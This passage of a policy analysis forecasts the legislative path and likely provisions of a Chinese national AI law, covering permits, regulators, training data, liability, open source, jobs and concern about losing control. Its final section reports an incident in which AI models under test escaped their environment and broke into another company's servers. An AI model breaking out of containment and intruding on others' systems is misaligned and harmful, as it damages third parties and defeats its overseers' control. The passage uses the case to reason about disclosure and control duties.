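The steps below are in the usual order, but some can happen earlier or later. In the example, the first reading in April 2027 would come before the annual plans, which in recent years the State Council and the NPCSC have published in May.

1. **A named drafter.** The first opportunity is the NPC committees' year-end replies to delegates who proposed laws. Such a reply revealed the science ministry's framework draft in 2024. A report that a ministry or an NPC body had finished a complete draft would be a clear advance on that.
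2. **A different verb in March 2027.** The NPCSC's yearly work report has promised "research" on AI legislation two years in a row. A promise to "make" an AI law would put it with the bills that the legislature actually expects to handle.
3. **A public draft from the government.** The cyberbullying bill reached this stage in July 2026, as AsiaOne reported. Public drafts are a good sign but not a guarantee. Of the 17 projects that the NPCSC moved up from Category II to Category I in 2023, 13 had already had one. The Cultural Industry Promotion Law had two in 2019 and still dropped from Category I to Category II.
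4. **A title in the 2027 plans.** The entry to look for is a bill for submission in the State Council's plan, with a drafter beside it, or a place on the NPCSC's list of first readings. Another preparatory entry would only bring the AI law back to where it was in 2023.
5. **Approval by the State Council.** For a government bill, this normally comes shortly before submission. A bill drafted by the legislature's own bodies would skip this step.
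6. **A place on a session's agenda.** The Council of Chairpersons settled the agenda for the August 2026 session one week in advance, according to NPC Observer. Even this is not certain, because the last legislature took a revision of the Enterprise Bankruptcy Law off an agenda at the last minute.
7. **A first reading, followed by a published text.** Only then do the intervals in the table begin to apply. The Personal Information Protection Law had its second reading six months after its first, so a similar gap would suggest that the AI law was keeping up with the fastest of the four.

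## What would the law be likely to contain?

There is no official draft, so predictions about the law's content rest on official plans and speeches, existing rules, local drafts and academic proposals. A prediction is well supported if several official texts point to it. It is plausible if there is some official evidence but also a realistic alternative, and speculative if it depends mostly on what scholars want.

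### One law or several?

"Comprehensive legislation" could take at least four forms:

- a framework law that sets principles, basic duties and a division of powers, and leaves the details to other texts;
- a promotion law, mostly about funding, data, computing power and talent;
- a detailed code with duties for each level of risk, like the EU's AI Act;
- several linked laws, each covering part of the subject.

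In May, the State Council promised general and narrower legislation separately, which fits a framework law with narrower laws or regulations around it. Wang Ruomeng of the planning agency made the same distinction in November, Caixin reported. There is therefore good evidence that narrower legislation will accompany any general law.

A detailed code is the least likely form, because it would leave little for the narrower legislation to cover. According to Geopolitechs, Wang Hongyu of the NPCSC's working body gave another reason in 2024: different uses need different risk levels, qualifications and liability rules.

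The words "healthy development" suggest a promotion law, but such a law could still impose duties. Wen Yuheng of China University of Political Science and Law told Outlook Weekly that Shenzhen and Shanghai legislated in 2022 mainly to help the industry get started, before large models had reached the public. The 2026 local drafts all have "promotion" in their titles, but they also bring together safety assessments, ethics reviews, algorithm filing and content labels. A national law could plausibly have the same mixture.

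The phrase could mean one statute or several texts, since 立法 ("legislation") can refer to either. The best recent sign that officials have a single central law in mind is that the planning agency used the title "Artificial Intelligence Law" in July, though it did not keep that title in November. A single central law is plausible, but the State Council could realistically issue a regulation instead.

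### What two scholars told Legal Daily

The fullest recent discussion of the law's content is an interview that the official newspaper Legal Daily published on 3 July 2026 with Zhi Zhenfeng of CASS and Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school. Both spoke as scholars and did not announce government policy. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) printed English excerpts without showing who said what, so the two scholars' answers can look like a single agreed position.

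Zhi gave three reasons for regulating individual fields before making a unified AI law. First, short, narrow rules have already worked in practice. Second, AI's uses differ so much that a law covering all of them could end up as empty principles. Third, lawmakers can learn from court cases, local laws and trial legislation when they write a national law.

Zhi's conditions for a unified law are also relevant to its content, because lawmakers cannot decide what to regulate, or how strictly, until they understand how companies use AI.

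Most of Zhi's priorities for the next three to five years address gaps Zhi named in the present rules: the supply and ownership of data, the low legal rank of filing and assessment rules, and unclear liability. Zhi also wants legislation to help algorithms and computing power circulate. Finally, Zhi wants China to connect its legislation with global governance and turn the principles in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative into practical measures.

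The priority on data, algorithms and computing power closely matches the State Council's May promise on AI's common elements. But Zhi described the current work as filling gaps in the existing field-by-field rules, so these priorities are a better guide to AI legislation as a whole than to the text of one general law.

Zhi also wanted the law to emphasize innovation by guaranteeing research funding, protecting intellectual property and helping China train and attract specialists. Under this proposal, regulators would use sandboxes and tolerate some honest mistakes. The law would also strictly limit the use of personal information and protect people against algorithmic discrimination in jobs and services.

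Dai saw the law's purpose differently and wanted it to concentrate on a two-layer framework. The first layer would list the social values and rights that everyone in the AI industry must take into account. The second would specify who decides each kind of question and by what procedure. He also wanted room for trial and error, social protections that keep the public's trust, and clear routes to compliance for data, models and applications.

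Dai's approach offers a way around Zhi's conditions, because lawmakers can decide which authority will write the rules for AI without knowing how AI will develop. The difficulty is political, since the ministries have more reason to dispute the division of powers than anything else.

The sandboxes have the strongest official backing of anything in the interview. In DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang notes that the national plan for 2026–2030 calls for "sandbox regulation" in emerging industries. The plan also calls for "trigger-based regulation", in which regulators let a technology develop and step in quickly once a concrete risk appears. The Nanjing and Hangzhou drafts both provide for limited trials of products whose risks are still uncertain.

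### The disputed provisions

| Issue | Likely content | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | Support for data, computing power, research and talent | Well supported |
| Trials | Sandboxes for new products | Well supported |
| Filing and security assessments | Both continue, with a firmer legal basis | Well supported that they continue; plausible that the general law includes them |
| Permits | No new permit for AI in general | Plausible |
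| Regulator | Existing departments, with one coordinating | Plausible |
| Training data | A general clause favouring reasonable use, with details elsewhere | Plausible |
| Liability | Mostly based on fault and on who controls the risk | Plausible |
| Liability for high-risk AI | The company must prove it was not at fault | Speculative |
| Open source | Support, with conditional relief from liability | Plausible |
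| Jobs | Monitoring of job losses, and retraining | Plausible |
| Most capable models | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Well supported |
| Most capable models | Mandatory tests for dangerous capabilities | Speculative |

### Permits or filing

The CASS Model Law would require permits for products on its negative list, while the Scholars' Draft relies on filing. Official texts are closer to the Scholars' Draft. According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter analysis of the March 2026 session documents, the national plan calls for stronger algorithm registration and security assessments. No senior official is known to have proposed a general AI permit.

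The newest academic draft also moves in this direction. Zhejiang University released the 99-article draft on 24 September, according to Red Star News' *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026). Scholars told Caixin that it responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms.

It is harder to say what "filing" would mean in a law, because regulators already have so much discretion to hold one up. A law that only repeated the word would leave that discretion unchanged. If the law listed the grounds for refusal, set a deadline and allowed appeals, filing would effectively become a permit system. Companies might still prefer that to the present system, because they could challenge a refusal.

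A general AI law could leave in place the separate permits required for particular uses, such as medical devices and self-driving cars.

### One regulator or many

Only the Model Law proposes a National AI Office, but in practice groups of ministries have jointly issued most of the existing rules.

Some proposals from inside the system also assume several departments will share the work. Miao Wei, a former industry minister who sits on the standing committee of China's top political advisory body, called in March for a multi-department mechanism to handle AI emergencies and hold regular drills, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*. Dai's framework would likewise divide decisions among authorities.

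China also tends to create agencies through general government reorganisations rather than through laws on a single subject. The 2023 reorganisation, for example, created the National Data Administration. The last three new Congresses each approved a reorganisation at their first session, so if leaders want an AI office, they could readily create it when the next Congress first meets in March 2028. An AI law passed before then would more likely name an existing body as coordinator, as the data protection law does with the Cyberspace Administration. It is uncertain which body that would be. The Cyberspace Administration has the most experience with AI rules, but the planning agency has recently spoken most forcefully about the law.

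### Training data

Both academic teams proposed letting developers train on some copyrighted works without permission, and officials have accepted the general aim. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society noted in the DigiChina forum that the national plan calls for a framework for reasonable use of AI training data.

But the details will probably be set outside the AI law. Zeng Lin, a lawyer in Hangzhou, told Procuratorate Daily that a court can use the 2023 generative AI rules to help decide how careful a developer should have been, but not to decide directly whether the developer infringed copyright. Zeng expected a revision of the Copyright Law, judicial interpretations and guiding cases to settle that question.

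Hangzhou is trying to go further with a draft that would moderately widen the fair use of copyrighted training data while protecting lawful rights, as Hangzhou's Daily Business News reported in *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节* (2026). A city cannot change national copyright law, so this clause shows what local officials want more than what developers may do. Outlook Weekly's interviewees asked for national rules on intellectual property in both training data and AI output.

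The rules on personal data are a little more settled. The Supreme People's Court's September opinions generally allow developers to train on personal information that is already lawfully public, within reasonable limits, unless the person has clearly refused. Lawmakers could create a similar opt-out for copyright holders. Procuratorate Daily found that some Chinese books already carry a notice forbidding their use for AI training, but it is unclear whether such notices will have legal force.

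### Liability

Both academic drafts would, in some cases, make companies prove that they were not at fault. The Supreme People's Court has chosen a milder starting point, which Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University explained in CCTV News' *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026). He said the court's opinions make liability depend on fault, so a company that did nothing wrong does not have to pay. The biggest argument during the drafting, he said, was over whether rules would obstruct innovation.

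A company can still be liable for harmful content that an AI produced. Li Jian, a judge at the court, said that a party's responsibility should match its ability to control the risk and its duty of care, according to Beijing News. A chatbot provider does not have to check every answer in advance, but it must take the necessary measures once a rights holder complains.

The opinions also help victims with evidence. If a company holds relevant records and refuses to produce them without a good reason, the court may accept the other side's claim about what they contain. This gives victims some of the benefit of a reversed burden of proof. In the case of the missed tumour, the patient could ask for the software's logs, and an unjustified refusal could help the patient's case. But the patient would still lose if the logs were complete and contained no evidence of fault.

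Some lawyers want stricter rules. Pan Jingui of Southwest University of Political Science and Law argued in Procuratorate Daily that developers shape a model's output by choosing the data, designing the model and filtering the results, so they cannot simply claim to be neutral intermediaries. Shanghai prosecutors had found a model that generated degrading pictures of soldiers on request. Li Shiliang, the NPC delegate from Sichuan, also called for tougher liability for developers and those who control AI systems.

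The national law could adopt the court's approach but reverse the burden of proof for a few dangerous uses. Only the reversal needs new legislation, which gives lawmakers a reason to address it, but officials have given little sign that they will. The law is more likely to state that AI is not a legal person and to divide responsibility among providers, organisations that deploy AI, and users. Outlook Weekly's interviewees put this first among the matters that need national rules.

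### Open source

The court's opinions are closer to the conditional relief in version 2.0 of the Model Law than to the full exclusion in the Scholars' Draft. A developer that provides code modules for free and openly describes their functions and safety risks may avoid liability. Shen Weixing linked this relief to the developer's inability to control what others do later.

The government clearly wants to support open source. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics research centre, noted in the DigiChina forum that the government promised in its March 2026 work report to support open-source AI communities. Hangzhou's draft has a full chapter on open source, but this support too comes with a safeguard, a system of graded safety assessments for open-source projects.

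A complete exclusion for open models would be harder to defend now than in 2024 because official concern about them has grown. In November, the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* described how criminals had used open-source tools to mass-produce false content. Conditional relief would let lawmakers support small developers without exempting the most capable free models from every safety duty.

### Jobs

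Employment was a minor subject in the academic drafts, although the Scholars' Draft would stop employers from dismissing people solely on the basis of AI. Officials now give it more weight. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* found that the national plan repeatedly mentions monitoring job losses, retraining workers and helping people who lose work. The Nanjing and Hangzhou drafts include similar measures, and Hangzhou's would also stop employers from using AI as a pretext for abusive layoffs. A national clause on monitoring and retraining would be easy to include, but a new restriction on dismissals would be much more contentious and might fit better in labour law.

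### Have lawmakers used the academic drafts?

The drafters' advisory roles and legislative experience gave them chances to explain their ideas to officials, but do not show that officials adopted them.

No public document shows that a ministry or the NPCSC has copied a provision from either draft or used either as its starting text. The NPC committee that revealed the science ministry's "framework draft" did not credit an academic source. Neither Zhi nor Dai mentioned the drafts in the Legal Daily interview, although Zhi belongs to the same academy as the Model Law's lead author. Zhi's preference for narrow laws first shows that CASS does not have one position on the subject.

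Some official rules resemble the drafts. The court's treatment of open source is similar to the Model Law's conditional relief, and its complaint procedure is similar to the safe harbour in the Scholars' Draft. But the Civil Code had a notice procedure for online infringements before either draft existed. The scholars may also have learned from legislators to treat high-risk products specially, since Shanghai provided for a list of them in 2022, a year before the Model Law.

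The drafts have plausibly influenced the range of options officials consider. They turned general disagreements into clauses that ministries and companies could criticise, and drafting them trained a group of specialists whom the government can consult. Predicting that a particular article will pass into the law is speculative. Little of an early CASS draft on data protection survived, which is a reason for caution.

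### Does concern about losing control change the content?

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* published an unusually stark warning about advanced AI. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals humans did not intend and might even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website republished this part of the essay on 27 November.

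The essay is about global governance and does not mention a Chinese AI law. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) reported that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considered the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post added that the essay does not call for slower development, and that some readers may see it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

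The official description of the danger has become much more serious, but the recommended response has barely changed. Qing Yuan called for a system of laws and regulations, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control. The same sentence had appeared on *Qiushi*'s website in July, in Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), an article about the break-in at Hugging Face. Xi Jinping had asked for monitoring, warnings and emergency response in April 2025, and the national plan included the same measures in March 2026.

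The plan named only data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches as examples of risk. By September, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) was reporting that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that researchers at the American company Anthropic had warned about. This is good evidence that a general law would include human control as a principle and provide for emergencies, but it does not yet make strict limits on powerful models likely.

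Qing Yuan wrote in the essay that traditional assessments cannot reliably predict what advanced agents will be able to do. A legal threshold based on computing power or a particular test could therefore quickly become outdated. Lawmakers might instead let regulators set and revise the thresholds, as both academic drafts do for their strictest categories. Qing Yuan also asked governments to leave industry room to experiment, alongside safety limits that nobody may cross.

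Zhong Yan's article is more useful for predicting specific duties. It called for guardrails on large models, safe deployment of frontier models, clear limits on what agents may decide, and records for tracing their actions. The closest official counterpart is Wang Ruomeng's promise that developers and operators will have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities.

Much would depend on the law's wording, as the Hugging Face case shows. OpenAI was testing models' hacking abilities with reduced safety restrictions and no direct internet access. The models escaped the test environment and broke into another company's servers, apparently looking for material about the test. Suppose the same thing happened at a Chinese company after a general AI law had passed.

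- **Human control.** A general principle would support enforcement, but it would not tell the company which precautions to take before the test.
- **Disclosure.** The company would have to report the incident if the duty covered internal tests as well as products on the market.
- **Emergency response.** A regulator could stop the tests quickly only if the law named the responsible authority and gave it that power.
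- **Agents.** Limits on access and complete records could reduce the damage and help investigators, if the law applied them to models in development.
- **Advance testing.** The company would need to check for dangerous capabilities before using the model internally only if lawmakers went beyond what officials have publicly proposed.

Four of these five depend on whether the law's duties begin during development or only when a company offers a product to the public. The national plan's call for risk management over AI's whole life cycle and both academic drafts support the earlier starting point. The law could plausibly cover development in general terms. Whether it would let regulators inspect an unreleased model is speculative, and companies would have strong commercial reasons to resist it.
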